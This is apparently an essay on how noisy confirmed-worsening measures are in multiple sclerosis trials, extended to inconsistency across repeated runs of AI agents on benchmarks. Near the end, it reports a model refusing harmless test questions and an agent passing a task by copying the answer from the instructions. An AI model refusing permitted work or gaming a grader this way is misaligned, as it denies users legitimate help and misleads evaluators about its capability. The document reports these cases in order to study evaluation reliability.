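The paper's abstract lists the 100% beside the other percentages, but that figure comes from a single event. Most events fall in the lowest band, where the score is least informative. At the best cutoff, 86% of events above it and 68% of events below it lasted, compared with 78% of all events. The score rated 0.66 at separating events that lasted five years from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The abstract instead gives 0.89, which measures how well the score ranked events by their time to improvement.

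Sharmin and colleagues also tested the score on data from a trial of the drug cladribine and its extension. Only 12 of the 667 events confirmed at 6 months later reversed, too few for a useful test. Follow-up lasted two to four years, which left little time for a patient to worsen, have that confirmed, improve, and have the improvement confirmed over another six months.

### Improvement after several years

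Trials often treat worsening without a relapse as more worrying, because it may mark the start of steady deterioration. In *Persistent progression independent of relapse activity in multiple sclerosis*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 4,713 MSBase patients with relapsing disease who had a first episode of such worsening (a PIRA event), confirmed at 6 months, and whose EDSS was then no higher than 4. Over a median follow-up of 8.7 years, 1,507 of them (32%) improved by at least one point and kept that improvement for at least six months.

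The improvement took a median of 2.6 years, and in a quarter of cases more than 4.3 years. A 6-month confirmation would miss most of these reversals, and even a 24-month confirmation would miss more than half. "Improved" doesn't always mean fully recovered. A patient who went from 2.0 to 3.5 and then back to 2.5 would count as improved, although she would still be half a point worse than at the start.

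As in the earlier studies, younger patients and those with lower scores were more likely to improve. Worsening in movement tended to last, as Sharmin and colleagues had also found. But Zhu and colleagues found that worsening in vision or brainstem functions was also more likely to last, whereas Sharmin and colleagues had found it less likely to last. The likely reason for the difference is that Sharmin and colleagues included relapses, which often affect vision or the brainstem temporarily. When these functions get worse without a relapse, the cause may be slow damage that doesn't heal.

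To compare long-term outcomes, Zhu and colleagues then matched each of the 1,507 patients who improved with one who did not, using age, disability at the time of the event, treatment and other characteristics. The patients who improved reached an EDSS of 6 at about a fifth of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.19).

That number is hard to interpret because patients were grouped by what happened after the PIRA event. A patient whose score climbs steadily from 3 to 6 never improves, so she belongs to the persistent group. A patient in the improved group must have avoided severe deterioration for long enough to improve. Matching doesn't solve this, because it only makes the patients similar at the time of the event.

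A simplified example shows how much bias this can create. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a 1% chance per year of reaching an EDSS of 6, whether or not they improve. Over 8.7 years, about 87 of them will reach it. Now suppose that 320 patients improve three years after the event, and that nobody improves after reaching 6. The improved patients can reach 6 only in the remaining 5.7 years, so about 18 of them (5.7%) do. The other 69 cases are among the other 680 patients (10.1%). The ratio of the two percentages is 0.56, even though improvement didn't change anyone's risk.

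The bias in this example is large but doesn't reach 0.19, so some of the reported difference is probably real. We would expect a real difference, since a patient whose score has dropped a full point has further to go before reaching 6. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that defining the groups by future scores may interfere with the comparison. It would be better to classify patients by their condition at a fixed date, such as three years after the event, exclude those who had already reached 6, and compare only what happened next.

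The Italian register gives a smaller estimate of how much persistence adds to a forecast. Portaccio and colleagues found that 30% of patients with PIRA confirmed at 24 weeks reached an EDSS of 6, compared with 37% of those whose PIRA was sustained. Both figures use the first visit as the baseline and a short relapse-free window. Membership in the sustained group also depends on later scores, so even this difference may be too large.

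### Fixed and moving baselines

How much worsening researchers find depends heavily on their definition. Of the 14,129 events that met at least one of the 48 definitions Kalincik and colleagues tested, only 2,656 met all 48. The paper reports this share as 17.3%, but its counts give 18.8%. Some disagreement was inevitable because half of the definitions counted only worsening that held at every later visit, so an event that reversed could not meet all 48.

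Studies still differ on whether confirmed worsening must last. *Family history of multiple sclerosis and long-term outcomes* (2026) counts worsening after one confirmation at least six months later, while *Cross-sectional brain volumetric measures and disability outcomes in relapsing–remitting multiple sclerosis* (2026) also requires it to last through follow-up.

The choice of baseline, the score that later scores are compared with, is also important. A fixed baseline is the score at the start of the study. A moving or "roving" baseline changes when the patient's score changes. Suppose a patient enters a study with a score of 4.0 while recovering from a relapse, improves to 2.5 over the next year, and later worsens to 3.5 and stays there. With a fixed baseline, she never counts as having worsened because her score never exceeds 4.0, but with a moving baseline she has a confirmed one-point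 rise from 2.5.

Kappos, Butzkueven and colleagues (2018), in *Greater sensitivity to multiple sclerosis disability worsening and progression events*, compared a fixed baseline with a moving one in 5,562 patients taking the drug natalizumab. They estimated that over about five and a half years, 20.3% of patients would have confirmed worsening by the fixed baseline and 37.1% by the moving one. For worsening unrelated to relapses, the moving baseline raised the estimate from about 10% to 24%. Biogen, which sells natalizumab, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

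A moving baseline can also create false worsening. If a stable patient who normally scores 3.0 happens to score 2.0 at one visit, her baseline may drop to 2.0, and two ordinary scores of 3.0 will then look like a confirmed rise. To address this, Kappos and colleagues lowered the baseline below the starting score only if a second low score followed at least 12 weeks later. This reduced the estimate from 37.1% to 29.7%, still well above the fixed-baseline figure. Some of the excluded events were presumably false, but others may have been real worsening after an unconfirmed improvement.

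Kappos and colleagues advise caution about using a moving baseline to compare treatments. If one drug helps patients improve early in a trial, their baselines fall, and a smaller deterioration is then enough to count as worsening. That alone could give the more effective drug more recorded worsening.

Resetting the baseline more often adds events that last about as well as the others. In the study by Müller and colleagues, resetting it after relapses and improvements, as well as after each PIRA event, increased the number of events confirmed at 12 months from 14,339 to 16,541, while persistence fell only from 83% to 82%. This is limited support for the moving baseline, because false worsening caused by a low baseline also tends to last.

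### Recovery, treatment or scoring error

Registries record scores but seldom the reason they changed, so a reversal may reflect recovery, the effect of a drug or an earlier scoring error. Portaccio and colleagues similarly note that improvements before worsening may reflect recovery from a relapse, fluctuating symptoms or differences between examiners.

Some of the evidence is consistent with patients recovering. Reversal is more common in younger patients and after a recent relapse, and the nervous system can repair itself better in both cases. Recovery could also explain some reversals of PIRA. *Progression independent of relapsing biology in multiple sclerosis* (2025) notes that recovery from a relapse can take up to a year, while definitions of PIRA often exclude only the first one to three months afterwards. Also, if a patient has a mild relapse that nobody records, her raised score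 can look like PIRA and her slow recovery like a reversal of it.

The evidence for a treatment effect is suggestive but weak. Zhu and colleagues found that patients taking the more powerful drugs at the time of a PIRA event improved at a 22% higher rate than other patients. They speculate that inflammation causes some PIRA events and that these drugs limit the damage. Müller and colleagues found the same tendency in their unadjusted figures. With their recommended definition, 85% of events in untreated patients lasted five years, compared with 81% in patients taking natalizumab and 79% in those taking fingolimod, another powerful drug. But neurologists tend to give the powerful drugs to patients with more inflammation, who may recover better whatever they take. When Müller and colleagues adjusted for age, disability and other characteristics, they found no clear difference for any drug.

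Scoring error is probably common too, because patients may see different neurologists over the years and the scale is least reliable at low scores, where reversals are most frequent. Kalincik and colleagues required certified examiners at every centre, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The 74% persistence of events confirmed at 6 months is not their positive predictive value, because some of the events that persisted were scoring errors and some that reversed were real while they lasted.

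## Re-analysed trials: is confirmed worsening more than noise?

Trials are better than registries for separating real worsening from scoring error, because trained examiners assess every participant on a fixed schedule. Several research groups have re-analysed old trial data to estimate how much EDSS worsening is real, and their results for relapsing disease are discouraging.

### When two examiners score the same patient

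The most direct way to measure scoring error is to have two people examine the same patient before the disease has had time to change. In *Should we still only rely on EDSS to evaluate disability* (2021), a junior neurologist and a specialist in multiple sclerosis examined 103 patients on the same day. They gave the same score to 67% of patients. For 17%, their scores differed enough to significantly change the patient's assessed level of disability.

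Some of this disagreement came from the complicated scoring rules. When an app calculated the score from each examiner's findings, the share of serious disagreements fell from 17% to 12%, although that drop may be due to chance. The junior neurologists' own scores differed from the app's 38 times, and the specialists' 14 times. Most of the serious disagreements remained with the app, so the examiners must have recorded different findings.

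Collins, Ivry and colleagues (2015), in *A comparative analysis of Patient-Reported Expanded Disability Status Scale tools*, collected older studies of the same kind. Across studies, two examiners of similar seniority scoring the same patient agreed exactly in 34% to 69% of cases and came within half a point in 65% to 89%. In the other 11% to 35%, they differed by at least one point, which is enough to count as worsening for most trial patients. If the second examiner is as likely to score too high as too low, about 5% to 18% of stable patients would seem to have worsened just because someone else examined them. The earlier worked example gave 6.6%, near the bottom of that range.

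Investigators try to have the same neurologist examine a patient every time, but this removes only part of the error. In one study that Collins and colleagues list, examiners who re-scored their own patients differed from their first score by at least one point in 11% of cases, the same rate as between two different examiners. Meyer-Moock and colleagues found that scores vary most between 1.0 and 3.5, where many patients in relapsing trials begin. They also point out that the studies reporting the highest reliability counted larger differences as agreement.

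Modern training hasn't eliminated disagreement between raters either. In *Neurostatus-SMARTCARE clinical trial* (Mallucci, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024), certified neurologists and specially trained nurses scored the same 100 patients with a standardised version of the scale. Their scores agreed for 87 patients, counting certain small differences that the researchers had decided in advance to accept as agreement.

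Studies like these leave out most of the fluctuation in a patient's condition between visits, so they understate how much scores vary in a trial.

### Counting improvements

Rater studies show that error can raise a score by one point, but not how many of the rises in a trial were due to error. To estimate that number, researchers count improvements using the same rules as for worsening, applied in the opposite direction.

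Suppose that patients are stable and that examiners' errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. If 10 patients seem to get worse, about 10 others should seem to get better. If a trial instead finds 15 patients worse and 10 better, then by this reasoning error accounts for about 10 of the 15, and only the excess of 5 is evidence that patients are really deteriorating.

Ebers, Heigenhauser and colleagues (2005), in *Multiple sclerosis, the measurement of disability and access to clinical trial data*, applied this method to patients from the placebo groups of 31 trials. Companies had given the data to a research centre in Munich, which divided the patients at random and kept more than half of them aside for checking results later. The main analysis covered 254 patients with relapsing disease and 171 with secondary progressive disease, the phase of steady deterioration that often follows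 it. All of them had visits about every three months for at least 15 months. For changes of one point or more, the counts were:

| Type of disease | Confirmation | Worsened | Improved | Improvements per 100 cases of worsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapsing | None | 124 | 100 | 81 |
| Relapsing | 3 months | 68 | 60 | 88 |
| Relapsing | 6 months | 46 | 45 | 98 |
| Secondary progressive | None | 94 | 49 | 52 |
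| Secondary progressive | 3 months | 78 | 28 | 36 |
| Secondary progressive | 6 months | 56 | 21 | 38 |

In relapsing disease, worsening was hardly more common than improvement, and longer confirmation didn't widen the gap. None of the differences was statistically significant. Ebers and colleagues repeated the strictest test, a one-point change confirmed at 6 months, on patients whose data they had set aside, and again found no significant difference. They concluded that none of the definitions they tested could be said to measure lasting disability in relapsing patients. They drew the same conclusion in their final version, *Disability as an outcome in MS clinical trials* (2008).

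In secondary progressive disease, worsening was clearly more common than improvement. Ebers and colleagues report that improvement was 53% as frequent as worsening, but that figure pools six definitions, three of which count changes of only half a point. For a confirmed one-point change, the figure is 36% to 38%. By the method's logic, more than a third of confirmed worsening in these patients is noise, and the rest is real.

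The result for relapsing disease, 46 against 45, is less conclusive than it looks because the counts are small. Chance could easily shift the difference by 18 or 19 in either direction, so the data are compatible with no real worsening, but also with real deterioration behind about 20 of the 46 cases.

Some of the worsening in the same data was probably more than error. Of the 68 rises confirmed at 3 months, 16 (24%) had reversed by the end of the trial, compared with 25 of the 60 improvements (42%). Improvements reversed more often than worsening under all six definitions, whereas error alone should make both reverse equally often. The evidence is limited, because the six definitions count many of the same events and because a new relapse can reverse an improvement.

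### Is improvement always error?

The improvement comparison makes the scale look noisier than it is, because it counts all improvement as error, and many patients with multiple sclerosis really do get better, at least for a while. People often join a trial because they have had several recent relapses (the relapsing patients in the Munich data had a median of three in the preceding two years), and some are still recovering when the neurologist records their baseline score.

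Ebers and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. Most of the trials had required patients to be stable for one to three months before entry. The researchers extended this to roughly four to six months or more by using the second visit as the baseline instead of the first. They also removed the scores recorded during known relapses. Neither change made a noticeable difference, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. In CombiRx, a fifth of the patients who recovered from a relapse took more than 180 days to do so, and the researchers couldn't remove scores from relapses that nobody had recorded.

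Ebers and colleagues also ran each patient's scores backwards in time. A patient who scored 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.0 would start at 3.0 and end at 2.0, turning her worsening into an improvement. If most patients were steadily deteriorating, the reversed scores should show far more improvement than worsening. But improvement and worsening remained about equally common. The researchers took this as further evidence that the scores mostly reflected variation unrelated to true disability.

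The backward analysis uses the last visit as its baseline, so the check rules out something odd about the entry visit as the cause of the original result. But it can't distinguish error from real changes that balance out. If 40 patients truly recover while 40 others truly deteriorate, the scores will look much the same whether they are analysed forwards or backwards.

The comparison can also underestimate noise, because a patient who starts at 1.0 can improve by at most 1 point but can worsen by much more. After two years, 9 of 161 relapsing patients in the Munich data had risen by at least 2.5 points and none had fallen that far. Some of those rises were surely real, but half of the patients in the main analysis had started at 2.5 or below, so few could have fallen by much more than 2.5 points.

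Time should help to separate deterioration from error. A stable patient's score is no more likely to be wrong in the second year than in the first, whereas real damage accumulates. We can see this in ASCEND, a trial of natalizumab in secondary progressive disease. *The MSIS-29 and SF-36 as outcomes in secondary progressive MS trials* gives the share of patients whose EDSS was significantly above or below baseline at each visit, without confirmation:

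| Week | Worse than baseline | Better than baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10.2% | 12.4% |
| 48 | 15.3% | 13.2% |
| 72 | 17.8% | 14.7% |
| 96 | 21.6% | 14.7% |

At six months, more patients were better than worse, so a trial of that length would have shown no deterioration. By week 96, the share who were worse had doubled, while the share who were better had barely changed. Even then, about two patients were better for every three who were worse.

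Other tests of disability have less of this problem. *Reliability of Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials in Secondary Progressive Multiple Sclerosis* (2020) compared the EDSS with two timed tests in the placebo groups of ASCEND and an earlier trial, IMPACT. One test times a 25-foot walk, and the other times how long the patient takes to put nine pegs into holes and remove them. Improvement on the timed tests stayed at around 10% or less throughout, while improvement on the EDSS was more common and rose along with worsening.

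### Reversals within a trial

Counting improvements gives an estimate for a whole group, but researchers can also follow the patients with confirmed worsening to see whether it lasts until the trial ends. Liu and Blumhardt did early work on this in 2000, using the placebo groups of trials in relapsing disease. Ebers and colleagues cite Liu and Blumhardt's study among those that found a high rate of spontaneous reversal when trials confirm worsening over less than a year.

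The CombiRx trial gave 1,008 patients interferon, glatiramer acetate, or both, and followed them for at least three years. *Comparison of the EDSS, Timed 25-Foot Walk, and the 9-Hole Peg Test* (2021) used the trial's data to compare confirmed with sustained worsening. At 24 months, confirmed EDSS worsening had a positive predictive value of 0.73 for sustained worsening. That is close to the five-year persistence found in the registries, although reversals had much less time to appear in the trial.

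Sthanu and Cutter (2024), in *Application of Markov Chains to Multiple Sclerosis Clinical Trial Data*, reached a similar figure using the same trial. They required confirmation at 6 months, and about 30% of the patients who met this standard later scored below the threshold at least once.

They also built a model that predicts a patient's next score from her current score alone. The model treats a patient who has just had confirmed worsening to 3.0 exactly like any other patient at 3.0. If confirmation identified permanent damage, her score should come down less often than the model predicts. The observed reversals mostly didn't differ significantly from the predictions. This test is weak because each comparison involved only 14 to 50 patients, but it gives no sign that confirmation adds much information beyond the current score.

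The exception was the group that worsened only to a score of 1 or 1.5, in which no patient reversed. Sthanu and Cutter suspect that some of these patients were wrongly scored 0 at baseline and correctly scored afterwards, in which case they hadn't really worsened and there was nothing to reverse.

They classed 86% of patients as "cyclers", who were above their baseline score at some visits and below it at others, but stable patients with noisy scores would look much the same. If the odds at the second CombiRx visit (27% scored higher and 31% lower) applied independently at each of 12 visits, about 97% of patients would be cyclers. The true figure for stable patients would be lower because the visits share a baseline, but noise could still explain the 86%.

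In CombiRx, as in the Munich data, the improvement comparison counted against the EDSS. Improvement on the EDSS was as frequent as worsening throughout three years of follow-up, while improvement on the timed walk stayed below 10%. Yet both measures had the same positive predictive value, 0.73. A measure can therefore produce few false improvements and still record worsening that later disappears, perhaps because the patients really had slowed down and then recovered.

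### Why an "ever crossed" curve can only rise

Trials usually report worsening as a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of patients who have had at least one confirmed crossing by each date, adjusting for patients who left the trial early. A patient is counted from her first confirmed crossing onward, even if she recovers the next month.

Suppose a trial follows ten patients and finds one new case of confirmed worsening every six months. The third patient to worsen stays worse, but each of the others is back below the threshold by the next visit.

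| Month | Have ever had confirmed worsening | Are worse now |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 3 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 5 | 2 |
| 36 | 6 | 2 |

The curve reaches 60% at month 36, when only 20% of the patients are worse than at the start. It correctly shows the share of patients who ever had a confirmed crossing, but a reader could mistake it for the amount of disability the group has accumulated. One of the two patients who are still worse at month 36 had her first confirmed crossing at that visit, so even the 20% may include someone who will soon recover.

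In CombiRx, the real gap was nearly as large. For worsening confirmed at 3 months, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at 36 months was 2.6 times a more conservative count from the same scores. The ratio was 2.9 for the walking test and 5.1 for the peg test.

Frequent visits make the problem worse, because each one gives a stable patient another chance to be counted as worsening, and later visits can't remove her from the count. Ebers and colleagues argue that the method suits outcomes that can't be undone, such as death, but not a score so easily changed by error and temporary relapses.

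### Worsening without a relapse

If temporary relapses were the main problem, worsening without a relapse (PIRA) should be a more trustworthy outcome. *Utility of Progression Independent of Relapse Activity as a Trial Outcome* (2025) tested this with 2,113 patients from AFFIRM and SENTINEL, two trials that compared natalizumab with placebo or interferon. Patients had visits every three months for two years. They counted as worse if their EDSS, timed walk or peg test deteriorated enough and the change was still there three months later.

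Only 8% of the patients met this standard, and most of them (6.8% of all patients) had PIRA. Improvements outnumbered PIRA events throughout the two years and occurred in every treatment group, including placebo. So adding the two timed tests to the EDSS had not solved the problem.

Symmetric error would make improvement and worsening equally common, so it can't fully explain an excess of improvements. Scores may also have fallen because patients were recovering from relapses that happened before the trial, or because of regression to the mean, since people are more likely to join a trial when they are doing worse than usual. Either would also inflate the improvement counts in the other re-analyses, so some of what those studies treat as error may not be error.

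In these trials, patients with PIRA were not a distinct group whose disease was progressing without inflammation. Many neurologists regard PIRA as a sign of slow nerve damage, separate from the inflammation that causes relapses. But brain scans showed signs of active inflammation in 42.2% of patients with PIRA in the first year, and in 42.4% of all participants at some point in the two years. Inflammation was thus at least as common in patients with PIRA as in the rest. Patients with active scans also developed PIRA no sooner than patients without them.

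### What randomisation can rescue

Sthanu and Cutter argue that trials could still lead to the right conclusion about a drug even if much of the worsening they count is false. Patients enter the treatment and control groups at random, so the scoring errors and reversals that inflate the amount of worsening should affect both groups alike.

Suppose that 20% of patients in the control group really get worse, compared with 12% of those on the drug, so the drug prevents 40% of the worsening. Now suppose that scoring error produces false confirmed worsening in 10% of the patients in each group who do not really get worse. The trial would then record worsening in 28% of the control group and about 21% of the treatment group, so the drug would appear to prevent only 26% of the worsening. The trial would also need about 550 patients per group, instead of 330, to have an 80% chance of detecting the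 difference.

Results from actual trials support a version of this defence. In two large trials of ocrelizumab in relapsing disease, 9.1% of patients on ocrelizumab had confirmed EDSS worsening, compared with 13.5% of those on interferon (Kappos, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Composite Confirmed Disability Worsening/Progression Is a Useful Clinical Endpoint*). If all of this worsening had been random error, the two groups should have had about the same rate, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

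Kappos and colleagues also found that a lasting slowdown on the timed walk predicted later EDSS worsening. Among patients whose EDSS had not worsened in the first 96 weeks, those who had slowed down later worsened on the EDSS at 1.7 to 3.3 times the rate of the others, depending on the trial. Random errors by the neurologist wouldn't be more common in patients whose walking had slowed months or years earlier. Roche, which sells ocrelizumab, sponsored the trials, and the paper's authors include employees of Roche and its subsidiary Genentech. Still, the pattern appeared in both relapsing and progressive disease, and it is hard to explain if EDSS worsening is only noise.

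European regulators have tried to reduce the noise. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products* (2015) calls for two consecutive examinations by the same physician at least 6 months apart, with trained examiners and standardised procedures. Some companies follow a similar rule. CTIS's *Efficacy and safety study of frexalimab (SAR441344) in adults*, an entry in a European trial register, lists worsening confirmed over 6 months as the main outcome and over 3 months as a secondary one. It also lists confirmed improvement as a possible benefit of the drug. Counting improvements is reasonable in a randomised trial because errors should produce equal numbers of false improvements in both groups.

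Longer confirmation does not correct a baseline score that was too low. This may partly explain why worsening in the Munich relapsing patients stood out from improvement no more clearly when confirmed at 6 months than at 3.

The defence from randomisation assumes that errors are equally common in both arms. The main threat to that assumption is an examiner who can guess which treatment a patient is getting, and many of these drugs have noticeable side effects that could reveal the treatment. Suppose a drug does nothing, but examiners who suspect a patient is on it tend to score borderline cases as not having worsened. If false worsening occurs in 10% of treated patients and 14% of controls, the trial will appear to show that the drug prevents 29% of worsening. Ebers and colleagues warn that a noisy outcome makes a trial more vulnerable to imperfect blinding, because it involves more borderline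 cases.

The two groups also need equal chances to record a crossing and to confirm it. If patients in one group have more visits, they will have more false worsening. If more patients drop out of one group, the result may depend on how the researchers treat raised scores that nobody could check. In the progressive trials, Kappos and colleagues counted such scores as confirmed, although leaving them out made little difference to their totals. Under the European guideline, companies should decide in advance how they will handle missing data and test whether other assumptions would change the result.

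PIRA raises a further difficulty because its definition depends on relapses. *Uncovering a bias in estimated treatment effects on PIRA* explains that researchers can separate PIRA from relapse-related worsening only if they detect that worsening correctly, which depends on when visits and relapses occur. A drug that prevents relapses changes this timing in one group but not the other, so classification errors can become unequal even though randomisation made the groups alike at the start.

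Even with perfect blinding and equal follow-up, a difference in confirmed worsening may not mean a difference in lasting disability. Suppose that 10% of patients in each group become permanently worse. In the control group, another 10% have relapses that take more than six months to clear up, and the drug reduces this to 4% in the treated group. Researchers would correctly record confirmed worsening in 20% of the control group and 14% of the treated group. The drug has spared some patients months of illness, but it has prevented no permanent disability. To distinguish temporary from permanent worsening, researchers would have to keep examining patients after confirmation.

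Randomisation also doesn't help to judge a single patient. When a trial compares two groups, false crossings in one roughly offset those in the other. A neurologist deciding whether a particular patient's treatment has failed has no control group to correct for false crossings, and neither does a developer deciding whether one AI model has crossed a danger threshold.

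## Repeated runs of the same AI model under the same conditions

Testers can run a frozen AI model as often as their budget allows, far more often than a neurologist can examine a patient. The results often differ between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5 that attempted each task in OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks, ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so the verdict from a single run depended on which run the testers looked at.

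### Why the results differ

The most obvious cause of differences between runs is that a model picks its words partly at random. Testers can prevent this by setting its "temperature" to 0, which makes it always pick the most probable word. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with three smaller agents, and also stopped other requests on the same server from affecting the models' calculations. With the models' randomness removed, three runs of a task should have ended in three successes or three failures. But one agent, UI-TARS-1.5, succeeded in 29.0% of runs and solved only 20.5% of tasks in all three. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer it was operating. If a page loads slightly later, for example, the agent sees a different screen and may act differently from then on.

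Turning off the randomness didn't always make the agents more consistent. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two agents but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third, which was built on the model Qwen.

Vague instructions can also make results differ between runs. An agent may interpret a request in one reasonable way in one run and in another reasonable way in the next, when the grader accepts only one of them. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%.

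On long tasks, a small change in a model's chance of completing each step can greatly change how often it finishes. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 32 steps, and a model has a 98% chance of completing each one, with no second attempts. It will finish the attack in about 52% of runs. If its chance at each step is 96%, it will finish in about 27%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, which makes the effect smaller.

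The test environment can also fail. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Claw-Eval*, a test suite for AI agents, by making simulated services such as email and calendars return errors or respond slowly. As the failure rate rose from 0 to 60% of calls, the share of tasks a model solved in at least one of three runs hardly changed, but the share it solved in all three fell by up to 24 percentage points.

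Accidental failures can be much rarer, at least in simple tests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) counted 5 errors in the testing software in 58,752 answers to single questions. Some models refused more often than this. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, although the questions were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because a model should answer such questions. In a test for dangerous capabilities, counting refusals or broken runs as failures would make a model look less capable than it is.

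### Success at least once, or every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If a model solves a task 60% of the time, the chance that it fails all three of three attempts is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so its pass@3 is about 94%. The chance that it succeeds all three times is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, so its pass^3 is about 22%.

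Testers don't know p, so they estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. The usual method is to look at every possible group of k runs. If a model succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to pick three of them. In 116 of those groups at least one run succeeded, and in 20 all three did, so the estimates are 97% for pass@3 and 17% for pass^3. Cubing the observed 60% would be easier, but on average it overstates pass^3.

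For a threshold that a single success can meet, such as breaking into a well-protected system without help, pass@k is the natural measure because it corresponds to an attacker who can keep trying until something works. The threshold must specify the number of tries, because pass@k can only rise as k grows, just as the "ever worsened" curve in a multiple sclerosis trial can only rise over time. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries.

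Pass^k suits a threshold that requires reliability, such as doing a job unattended without a mistake. A rule that requires a crossing in both of two runs is pass^k with k = 2. Our 60% task would satisfy it only 36% of the time, so testers who applied it to a single-success threshold would usually miss a capability that the model has. If the threshold is itself a success rate, testers need neither measure. They should estimate the average rate, using extra runs to make the estimate more precise.

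An average success rate doesn't show how consistent a model is on individual tasks. One model might solve the same 60% of tasks every time and never solve the rest, so its pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) and pass^3 (success in all three) are both 60%. Another might have a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so its pass@3 is 94% and its pass^3 is 22%. Both models could get the same score on a single run of the whole test.

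### Following individual successes

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether a recorded success lasts. They tested five AI agents on Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long professional tasks graded by scripts. Each agent made one recorded attempt at each task, then repeated 50 of the tasks five times with the same settings. The researchers noted whether an agent's five repeats of a task all fell in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

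The share of tasks that changed band ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recorded passes were somewhat more stable. Of the five agents' 84 recorded passes among the repeated tasks, 60 (71%) held in all five repeats. In another 20 cases, the five repeats disagreed with one another. In the remaining four, the repeats agreed with one another but not with the recorded pass, including one perfect score followed by five zeros.

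One of the others shows how a confirmed crossing can lapse. GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks on a task about annotating genetic variants, then scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 on five repeats. A tester who stopped after the second run would have called the result confirmed. The third run also succeeded, but the fourth failed. The success was also suspect because the agent had copied the answer from the task's instructions instead of calculating it, which no number of repeats could reveal.

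Sediqin and colleagues applied the same method to Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer. They took the five runs from a public leaderboard and treated the earliest as the recorded one. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 (38%) didn't hold in the later runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was the least consistent agent on this test, with 11 of its 19 passes not holding, although it had varied least on Agents' Last Exam. Consistency therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model, and perhaps on the leaderboard entrants' own software and settings, which the researchers didn't control.

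Five runs are also too few to show that a task is stable. A model with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two separate campaigns and found different rates of instability. In one, 25.3% of 87 tasks changed band. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, 46.0% did. Chance would only occasionally produce a gap that large, and the paper doesn't identify another cause. But the gap came from tasks that the agent had originally failed or only partly solved. In both campaigns, 5 of the 15 recorded passes proved unstable.

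Models are somewhat inconsistent even on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and ran each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The strictest measure in the study requires four correct answers to each of four variants of a question, or 16 in a row. These five models averaged 85.8% on it, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

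Part of that drop comes from changing the wording or picture, not from repetition. When the models only had to answer the identical question correctly four times, the best five still scored 94% to 98%, while the weakest fell from 69% on a single try to 53%. The questions were also harder for AI than they look, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had already answered incorrectly.

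Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. The rest came from questions that a model got right in some runs and wrong in others. Re-testing can expose this inconsistency, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will look consistent.

### Scores for a whole set of tasks

Results on individual tasks can change a great deal between runs while the overall score barely moves, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Ye and colleagues ran 14 models three times each on Claw-Eval at temperature 0. A model passed a task if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1. Of the 161 general office tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 80.8% at least once and 55.9% every time, so it passed about 40 tasks in some runs and failed them in others. Yet its average score had a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage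 points across the three runs. The median standard deviation for all 14 models was 1.2 points.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the model has an even chance of passing each of 40 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 121. The number of tasks it passes will have a standard deviation of about 3, or 2% of the 161 tasks. Partial credit makes the average score even steadier, since the model can fall below the pass mark on a task while losing only a few hundredths of a point.

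A threshold set on a whole-suite score should therefore produce the same result more often than one set on a single task, unless the score is close to the cutoff. Larger swings also occur. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), cited by Sediqin and colleagues, examined 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks and found that a single run's overall score could differ by up to 6 percentage points depending on which run the researchers selected. A model could therefore fall below a 50% cutoff in one run, at 47%, and exceed it in the next, at 53%.

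The choice of measure can change how models compare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 82.9% of Claw-Eval's office and conversation tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3). But Claude passed 67.8% of the tasks all three times (pass^3), and Gemini only 57.8%. A threshold based on pass^3 could therefore separate two models that a threshold based on pass@3 would treat alike.

The pass^3 ranking also depends on the pass mark. Small changes to the mark had little effect, but a much stricter mark changed the order of the models somewhat more. Ye and colleagues recalculated the ranking with other marks and compared each result with the original using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.89 with a mark of 0.70, 0.93 with a mark of 0.80, and 0.74 with a mark of 0.90. Of the 91 pairs that the 14 models form, about five, three and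 12 changed order, respectively.

### Cyberattack simulations

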